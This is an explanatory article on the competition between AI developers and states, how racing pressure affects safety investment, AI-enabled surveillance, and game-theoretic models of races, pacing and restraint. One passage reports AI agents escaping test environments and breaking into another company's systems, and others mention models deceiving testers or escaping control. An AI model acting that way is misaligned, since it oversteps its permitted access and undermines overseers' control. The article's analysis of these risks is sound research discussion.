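# The AI race, its effect on safety investment, and the use of AI for surveillance and authoritarian control

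## What the AI race is, and how it bears on safety and surveillance

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between governments, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. The competitors expect a large reward for being first or staying ahead, and many researchers worry that the hurry leads them to spend too little on safety. Governments also use AI to watch and control people. This use of AI has its own literature, but it has become hard to separate from the race because American companies and officials often say they are moving fast because a dictatorship might otherwise have the best AI.

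### The races that one phrase covers

People use "the AI race" to mean at least three competitions: between companies for business, between states for power, and among companies and states for AI that can do AI research. These competitions overlap, but an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

Companies compete for customers, investors and scarce engineers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that there are around five serious contenders, though there may be as few as two or as many as a dozen. The leading companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers because they build the most capable models of their time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. The Chinese firms have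 less money. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone. Chinese firms often compete on price instead. When Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it charged half of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

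States are competing on AI for economic and military advantage. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins". It is less clear what that nation would win. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the US-China rivalry, separates four fronts: which country builds the most capable models, which puts them to best use at home, whose technology the rest of the world runs on, and which stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. A country can lead on one front and trail on another, and the two governments do not seem to be after quite the same thing. American companies use the best chips to try to build the most capable models, while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper models that anyone can download. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*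 attributes China's choice partly to constraints on its industry and partly to Beijing's policy.

Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. Whether there is one matters for safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes a race with a definite endpoint from a perpetual one, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. Speed is an advantage in both, especially when the gap between competitors is small. But a company that falls behind in a perpetual race can hope to catch up later, which presumably makes a desperate gamble on safety less tempting.

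The competition to build AI that automates AI research comes closest to having a finish line. A developer would use its models as researchers to help build a better model, which would do better research, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks it has begun. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own next generation (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If that continues, a small lead could grow into a large one.

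*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not divide neatly among more workers and machines. Followers can also copy the leader. Askell and her co-authors called the case for a definite endpoint to the race speculative in 2019. It is less speculative now, but faster research alone does not show that the leader would get permanently ahead.

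### Who leads in December 2026

American companies lead Chinese ones by about three months on the most recent public measure. The measure compares closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers and sells access to, with open-weight models, whose numerical parameters ("weights") the company publishes so that anyone can download and run them. The best closed models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

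Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

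The three-month estimate is based on public releases, so unreleased models could make the true gap wider or narrower. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they did not release. If American labs hold back more than Chinese labs, the true gap is wider. But Chinese labs hold models back too, and Anthropic observed in May that they seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best work proprietary. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The estimates range from about three to nine months, and nobody in this debate thinks American models are years ahead in quality.

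The lead in computing power ("compute") is much larger. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. It comes from American and allied companies' dominance of advanced chipmaking and from US export controls, which restrict the sale of the best chips to China. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. China's biggest advantage is electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States has added roughly 200.

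Despite the shortage of chips, Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones through skilled engineering, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses them of distilling models illicitly and on a large scale. China accuses the US of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Distillation makes a lead in model quality fragile. Parrack argues that the US cannot rely on its lead while a foreign state could distill its models or steal their weights.

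### What developers give up for safety

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to making its AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. In a race, the alternative is usually to use these resources to develop AI faster.

The most visible cost of careful AI development is financial. Askell and colleagues list what a company may have to spend money on: collecting and checking data, testing the system, studying its likely effects on society, and sometimes original research into how to make it reliable at all. They add that the company may never earn this money back through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. Some of the cost never appears in a budget because it is lost income. A carmaker that limits the speed of its self-driving cars sells a worse product, and a company that refuses to build a certain face recognition system on civil liberties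 grounds loses the contract.

Staff may be harder to find than money. Ferguson estimates that the elite engineers and data scientists in the field number in the hundreds. An engineer who spends a year working out why a model deceives its testers cannot spend that year making the next model more capable, though some discoveries help with both. Governments face the shortage too. The US government's centre for AI testing and standards has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than one senior researcher earns at a top lab.

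In the short run, a developer can buy only so many chips, and it must divide them between training new models, serving paying customers, and running safety tests and experiments on existing models. A large lead in compute might ease this tradeoff. Parrack argues that American labs could match China's speed of research with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety and for security against theft. But nothing forces them to do so, and a lab that worries more about its American rivals than about China would still want every chip for research.

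Time is another form of safety investment. A developer can hold back a finished model until outsiders have tested it, or train the next one later than it could have. Amodei's essay proposes "pacing" the whole industry, which means limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Competition discourages this form of safety investment most directly. Askell and colleagues explain that careful development puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when being first is most valuable, because the first company can tie customers to its product and secure scarce talent, data and hardware before its rivals do.

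The trade-off between speed and safety is not inevitable. Being first is often worth less than it looks, and companies that enter a market late can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and borrow its research. Carelessness can also cause delays. During 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and suggests that it might have made as much progress at a steadier pace. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one bad year at one company, and OpenAI presumably expected to avoid these setbacks.

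If customers rewarded caution, companies would try to outdo each other on safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top and says that Anthropic has tried to start one. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others do or might. Which one happens depends partly on whether buyers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Askell and colleagues doubt that most can, because customers can't inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software. The next section covers formal models of when competitors gain from cutting safety.

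### Mass surveillance and authoritarian control

Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing data on whole populations rather than on named suspects. Tapping one person's phone under a warrant is targeted surveillance. If the police run a camera network that compares every passing face with a database, that is mass surveillance, even if they are looking for only one person. The definition does not depend on the type of government, and democracies carry out mass surveillance too.

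Authoritarian control is broader than surveillance. It covers the ways a government that citizens cannot remove keeps them from organising against it, by watching them, censoring what they read, spreading propaganda, and punishing or threatening those who disobey. AI could help with all of these. Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, identifies four tools that autocracies could use against their own citizens. The Decoder lists them as swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI-powered mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to one person over years, and AI advice on strategy.

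Anthropic argues that AI could change dictatorship because repression has always needed people to carry it out. Somebody has to read the letters and make the arrests, and those people cost money, get tired and sometimes refuse. Sufficiently capable AI might do much of their work. This is a forecast about future systems, and evidence about today's cameras and censorship software can support it only indirectly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes AI surveillance that gives a regime control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. It classes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, from which humanity could not recover.

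The hope that customers will reward safety is weaker for surveillance systems, because the customer is the one doing the watching, and the people being watched cannot take their business elsewhere. Askell and colleagues use face recognition as an example of such harm to outsiders. In their example, a company may prefer to build safeguards against misuse, but the safeguards may cost more than they bring in if the law neither forbids the misuse nor makes the company liable. Microsoft gave this as a reason for asking governments to regulate face recognition.

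### Two links between the race and surveillance

Some people argue for racing because they fear authoritarian AI. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use everywhere. China is the only country besides the US with well-funded labs near the frontier, and its government already uses AI to censor speech and police ethnic minorities. Anthropic therefore wants the US to tighten its export controls, stop distillation and aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says a large lead would also improve safety, because in a close race companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

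In a passage quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, Amodei admitted that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

Some of the companies making this argument stand to benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI invoked China while pressing for a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and then won government contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Anthropic would benefit from export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. The argument could still be correct, and the discussion near the end about whether to win the race or slow it takes up that question.

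The race can also affect surveillance at home, because a government that is afraid of falling behind may weaken the rules that would limit surveillance. According to Ferguson, the legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 asked Congress to override state laws that conflict with a national strategy of "global AI dominance" and not to create a new body to regulate AI. In May Trump put off an executive order on voluntary government review of new models, telling reporters that the US was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version in June. Leading the Future, a political campaign group with backing from an OpenAI co-founder, makes the same argument against AI rules in general and had raised more than $125 million in a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*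 accuses the administration of also pushing allies to loosen their own controls on AI.

These examples concern AI rules in general, so extending them to surveillance is partly an inference. The framework would bar states from regulating AI *development*. A state law on when the police may use face recognition governs its *use*, so it might survive, depending on how broadly Congress and the courts interpret the wording. The race can also lead to surveillance more directly because, as Amodei warns, the tools that a democracy builds to fight autocracies can be "turned inward". A system that finds foreign agents in a mass of phone records can find domestic protesters in the same way. Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Someone would have to enforce that limit on the agencies that hold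 the tools, while those agencies can point to China as the reason they need them.

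## Why a race can lead developers to cut safety

A company that fears an AI disaster may still risk causing one if it thinks caution would let a competitor win the race. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this choice. They mostly agree that a close race for a large prize makes competitors less careful. They disagree about whether extra competitors increase the danger, whether rivals should know how close the race is, and how far ordinary market pressure can make them more careful.

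### A model of the race to build the first powerful AI

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill and resources) and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, because no other team builds its AI.

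A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

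Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. Call the most capable team the leader, the next one the follower, and the gap between their capabilities the lead. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − lead. The follower has two options:

- If it overtakes, it wins with an AI that works with probability s − lead, so its expected payoff is s − lead.
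- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

Overtaking pays when s − lead is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > lead/e. The leader therefore goes up to lead/e and no further, unless lead/e is more than 1, in which case it can be completely safe:

winner's safety = the smaller of 1 and lead/e

Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model. The paper also derives the follower's safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. When the lead is smaller than e, this makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

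If the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety at e = 1 is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.4, its safety is 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. The follower's expected payoff from staying behind is then 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety to 0.45, which would also give it an expected payoff of 0.45, so it has nothing to gain.

If complete safety would delay a developer by ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months. At e = 1, the leader can spend only those three months on safety. At e = 0.4, it can spend seven and a half months, because the follower would rather let a careful leader win than win carelessly itself. Nobody knows how many months complete safety would take, or whether any amount of time would be enough, so the model can't forecast the danger of the actual race.

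Both teams in the example would be better off if both were completely safe: the leader's expected payoff would be 1 instead of 0.75, and the follower's 0.6 instead of 0.45. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.7. The leader would have to respond by cutting its own safety, and this race to the bottom would continue until the teams reached the equilibrium.

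Lower enmity makes every version of the model safer, and Bova and colleagues study one way to lower it. Companies would promise to donate part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, so that losing the race would be less bad for them. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the companies pledge half the prize, and they regard a donation as 20% as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula then gives an effective enmity of about 0.44, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.375 to 0.675. Companies gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. The obvious weakness is that a winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

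### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The reason is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, there are n teams, with capabilities distributed uniformly between 0 and some maximum μ. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

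If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and the cut makes it more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

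For e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, extra teams slightly reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. The weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

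The table also shows why Armstrong and his co-authors wrote of a "curse of too much information". Teams that learn they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. In their model, though, sharing information about rivals can still help when enmity and μ are both low.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the curse depends heavily on how much luck the race involves. In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins, but in theirs it only has a better chance, which depends on a number m that they call decisiveness. At m = 0 every team is equally likely to win. At m = 6 a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and as m grows without limit the model approaches Armstrong's. Competitors who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety, but they may also find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut it. In the example the paper plots,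 with an enmity of 0.9, knowing rivals' capabilities is safer than not knowing them below m = 6 and more dangerous above it. Not knowing one's own capability remains at least as safe as knowing it, but a developer can hardly choose not to know.

They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the US was far behind. The US built missiles in a hurry, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik publicly demonstrated a small Soviet lead, and it also set off a race. The US launched its own satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but they don't test the model, because the authors chose them to fit it.

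The AI race is partly open and partly secret, since anyone can test a released model but rivals must guess at unreleased ones. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes most recent AI models fairly well. If decisiveness is high in AI, better information about rivals may do harm, though nobody has measured it.

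The original model may also be too reassuring in two ways. In it, losers can't cause a disaster, and a bigger lead always reduces the risk. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser's precautions affect the danger, competitors cut safety further, because each controls only part of the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states, in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors report that a larger gap raises the risk in that model when enmity is high.

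### Racing when winning is worth less than nothing

The teams in Armstrong's model never regret that the race exists, because their worst possible payoff is 0. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that might regret it. These firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

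In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms still race when the number is above that level, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that whoever wins has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, in which every firm loses 1, and a 40% chance of a safe victory, in which the winner gains 1. Winning is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while letting a rival win is worth −0.6. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that can't stop the others would still rather win. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they "may as well participate".

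A worse disaster does not necessarily deter developers from racing. If disaster is worth −10 to each side instead of −1, winning is worth −5.6 and losing −6, so the advantage of winning is still 0.4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mainly argues that a catastrophe that hits both sides equally does not affect either side's decision about whether to move first. This argument is strongest if a competitor can't change the probability of disaster. In Armstrong's model, a team that cuts safety makes disaster more likely, so the fear of disaster gives it a reason not to.

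Firms in this position have a selfish reason to want regulation. A limit on everyone brings them closer to the slow race they all prefer, while a firm that slows down alone may lose. UChicago Harris uses this to explain why AI leaders ask for rules while investing billions in development. The pattern was easy to see by September, when Axios published *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which described a debate inside OpenAI about how fast the race could safely go. But an established company might also like rules because they keep new competitors out, and we can't tell from the model which motive a company has.

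The right regulation also depends on how many firms are competing. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can leave more room for safety, but when there are more, they intensify the race. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with only a few developers. A firm might also help by credibly committing to slow down first, because in the model its rivals respond by slowing down too.

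Having more firms in a race may not make it more dangerous. Polborn, one of the three authors who claim that it does, had reached the opposite result a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the players *less* reckless. Merging AI companies might then do little good unless only one was left.

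### When competition makes companies more careful

Safety can also help a company compete. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier of a language model and several businesses that build products on it. If the businesses are travel agencies, for example, one agency's chatbot might damage its reputation by giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer, which lowers its costs and helps it take sales from the others. Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profits.

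The supplier has a weaker incentive. Its safety work benefits every business that uses its AI model, but it has to bargain over fees and can't collect the full value of that work, so it may spend too little. More competition among the businesses doesn't always raise total safety spending, because it also reduces the profits that fund safety work. Tsoy's main economic model has only one supplier, so it doesn't include a race between frontier developers. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. The result is encouraging for products such as travel agency chatbots, but it is weak evidence about whether a lab would delay a dangerous model.

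Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two rival firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. Early release shows whether the system is safe, while testing catches only some unsafe systems. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system is unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, a safe release earns a firm 1 per period, and an unsafe release costs it 4. Releasing now loses 0.5 on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4). After a clean test, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 8%, and a release earns about 0.6 on average. A monopolist that cares equally about both periods would test first.

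When two firms compete, both may release too early, because the first to release keeps more than half the market if its system proves safe. In some cases, each firm would be happy to wait if the other did, and rushes only because it expects the other to rush. This is described as a race driven by the fear of missing out.

But a firm can also gain by letting its rival go first. If the two systems are similar, the rival's release shows whether the firm's own system is likely to be safe. When tests are poor, both firms may hold back in the hope that the other will release first, even though an early release would increase their combined profit. In the model, as the chance of an unsafe system rises, firms switch from racing to waiting, until the risk is so high that neither would release early even without competition. Similarity can also encourage early release, because it makes it more likely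 that both systems are safe, which increases the value of capturing the market early.

These results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whom a failure harms. In the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita, a disaster harms careful and careless developers alike. In Tsoy's model, a careless business bears the losses from its own accidents. Choi and his co-authors assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage, so its rival survives to learn from the mistake. Even then, their firms race to the bottom on safety when being first is valuable enough. A single company could therefore be very careful about chatbots that embarrass its customers and much too careless about a model that might escape human control.

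Law can make more failures expensive for the company that causes them. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also want to reach the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the usual case for racing treats the competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It rejects this case, arguing that advocates overestimate the rewards of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

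*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, shows that whether a side gains by building AI depends on q, the probability of doom, in which the winner's AI escapes control. Let W be the payoff from winning with an AI that stays under control, −W the payoff from losing to such an AI, and D the harm from an AI that escapes control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is better than 0 only if q is less than W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. The table shows one side's expected payoffs above and below that threshold, with W = 1 and D = 9.

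| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both sides build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the other side builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side does better by building if the other builds, but by holding off if the other holds off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will stay. Mutual restraint is stable in a stag hunt if each side is confident that the other will hold off.

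The 10% threshold depends on a guess about how leaders weigh winning against doom. The threshold is 50% for a leader who thinks winning would be as good as doom would be bad, and one reader of the essay pointed out that leaders might value winning very highly if it could save them from ageing and death. The two sides also need roughly similar beliefs about the probability of doom. If one government puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will want to build regardless of what the second promises, and the second has to plan for that.

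Neither game quite fits a race in which developers choose how safe to be. In Armstrong's model, a leader with a large enough lead has no reason to cut safety, and a follower far enough behind gains nothing by trying to overtake. Askell and colleagues use a looser term that fits better, a collective action problem. Everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each company expects to do better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. If those expectations change, the best choice may change too.

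Askell and her co-authors identify five conditions that make cooperation on safety easier: companies trust each other, they gain a lot if all cooperate, they lose a lot if none do, a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much, and a company that cheats doesn't gain much. A race for AGI could easily meet the condition about shared losses, but it falls well short on the last two if a few months' lead is worth a fortune. They suggest that companies work together on shared research problems and open more of their development to outside oversight. Companies that agree on a minimum level of safety can still compete to build better products.

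## When rivals hold back and when they keep racing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms find it so hard to stop when all of them want to.

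In most of the models described so far, each competitor chooses its precautions once. Real developers watch each other for years and can speed up or slow down in response. A firm that expects its rivals to speed up if it does has a reason to hold back that it would not have if each firm chose only once.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

The same two economists work out when this reason is strong enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms as follows:

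- At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability A grows at that speed, and its rival can see it.
- A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1. It stands for the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle.
- There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard λ is the rate at which this disaster occurs.
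- Until then, a firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can race at speed 1, or they can *pace* at speed g, staying on the threshold and taking no risk. Let the hazard above the threshold be constant, and let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Relative to its current profit, each firm's future is worth:

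- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, because profits grow at rate g(α − β)
- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race, because profits grow faster but the hazard works like an extra discount rate

Both firms do better by pacing when the hazard λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down together. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.06, this cutoff is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, or about 3% a year if time is in years.

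With made-up values of α = 0.10, β = 0.04 and r = 0.08, pacing is worth 20 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing is worth 25 times that profit at a hazard of 2%, but only about 17 times at 4%.

Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff at (1 − g)α, which is 5% in this example. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by being the only one to depart from it.

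| Hazard | In the example | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 3% a year | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 3% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows as capability rises further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

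### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

At a hazard of 4%, both firms prefer pacing, but both may still race. If two firms are level and one slows down alone, the other still pushes the frontier forward, so the slower firm loses profit without reducing the danger.

A firm that is ahead can reduce the danger for a while by slowing down, because it sets the frontier. But it loses more profit growth by slowing alone than by slowing together with its rival. When both firms slow from 1 to g, each loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress but avoids (1 − g)β of damage from its rival's. A leader that slows alone loses the full (1 − g)α. In the example, it would give up 5% a year in profit growth to avoid a 4% hazard, so it keeps racing.

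Fudenberg and Koh give a case in which a firm with a slight lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader's future is then worth 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing down would have left the leader better off if the rival had responded by pacing. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do.

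The firms can make pacing stable if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever once the other stops. The threat is credible in the middle region because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races.

Even firms that are willing to pace will race if safety is too far behind. In the example, with a hazard of 4%, two evenly matched firms that had already passed the threshold would pause for up to about 2.8 years to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, they would race, because they would lose too much growth and face too much risk while waiting. The model is therefore less encouraging for anyone who thinks AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety research.

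Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 1.2% and 2%, and at a hazard of 4% only pacing remains an equilibrium. Firms in the model cannot change g, but in a real race they might move staff and chips out of safety research, which would lower g and make racing more attractive. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

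### What firms cannot see

Threatening to race can deter a rival from speeding up only if the firm making the threat would notice. In the one-shot models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where firms can't respond to each other over time, learning that a rival is close can be dangerous. When firms can respond, seeing a rival's progress quickly makes restraint easier, because a firm that breaks it has less time to gain before the other reacts.

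Fudenberg and Koh represent the secrecy of unreleased models as a lag L between when a firm builds a model and when it releases it, which is when rivals first see it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g), and its rival cannot erase that lead by racing afterwards. When the effective hazard is between the lower and upper cutoffs, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and at or above the upper cutoff, it can survive at any lag. Racing remains a possible outcome however short the lag is.

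The longest lag that still allows pacing varies widely within the middle region. With the numbers above, the formula gives almost 13 years at a hazard of 4% but only about one year at 3.1%, where pacing is barely better than racing. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, which may be closer to the pace of AI, the limits would be about 15 months and five weeks. Secrecy does the most damage when firms have little to gain from pacing.

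Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. They name METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This has begun on a small scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered one month and was meant to judge the risk from AI agents inside the companies. To expose a secret sprint in time, evaluators would have to look often and tell the other companies what they saw.

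*Racing to Ruin* deals with a harder decision, because a firm that stops can never restart. In this model, the danger comes from developing AI further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

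When the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first sees its profits shrink as its rival's technology improves and its own does not. The rival may also still cause a disaster. Each firm would therefore like the other to stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by holding out but each hopes to outlast the other.

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, slow news alone keeps firms racing forever only if it is extremely slow. With time measured in years, a continued race leads to disaster after one year on average. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current annual profit, while safety after both firms stop is worth 10 times that profit. Because safety is worth so much more, a firm gains by stopping first as long as the news takes less than 15 years on average to reach its rival, even though at 15 years the rival has only about a 6% chance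 of hearing in time. When news is fast, firms always stop eventually, and the expected distance they go past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

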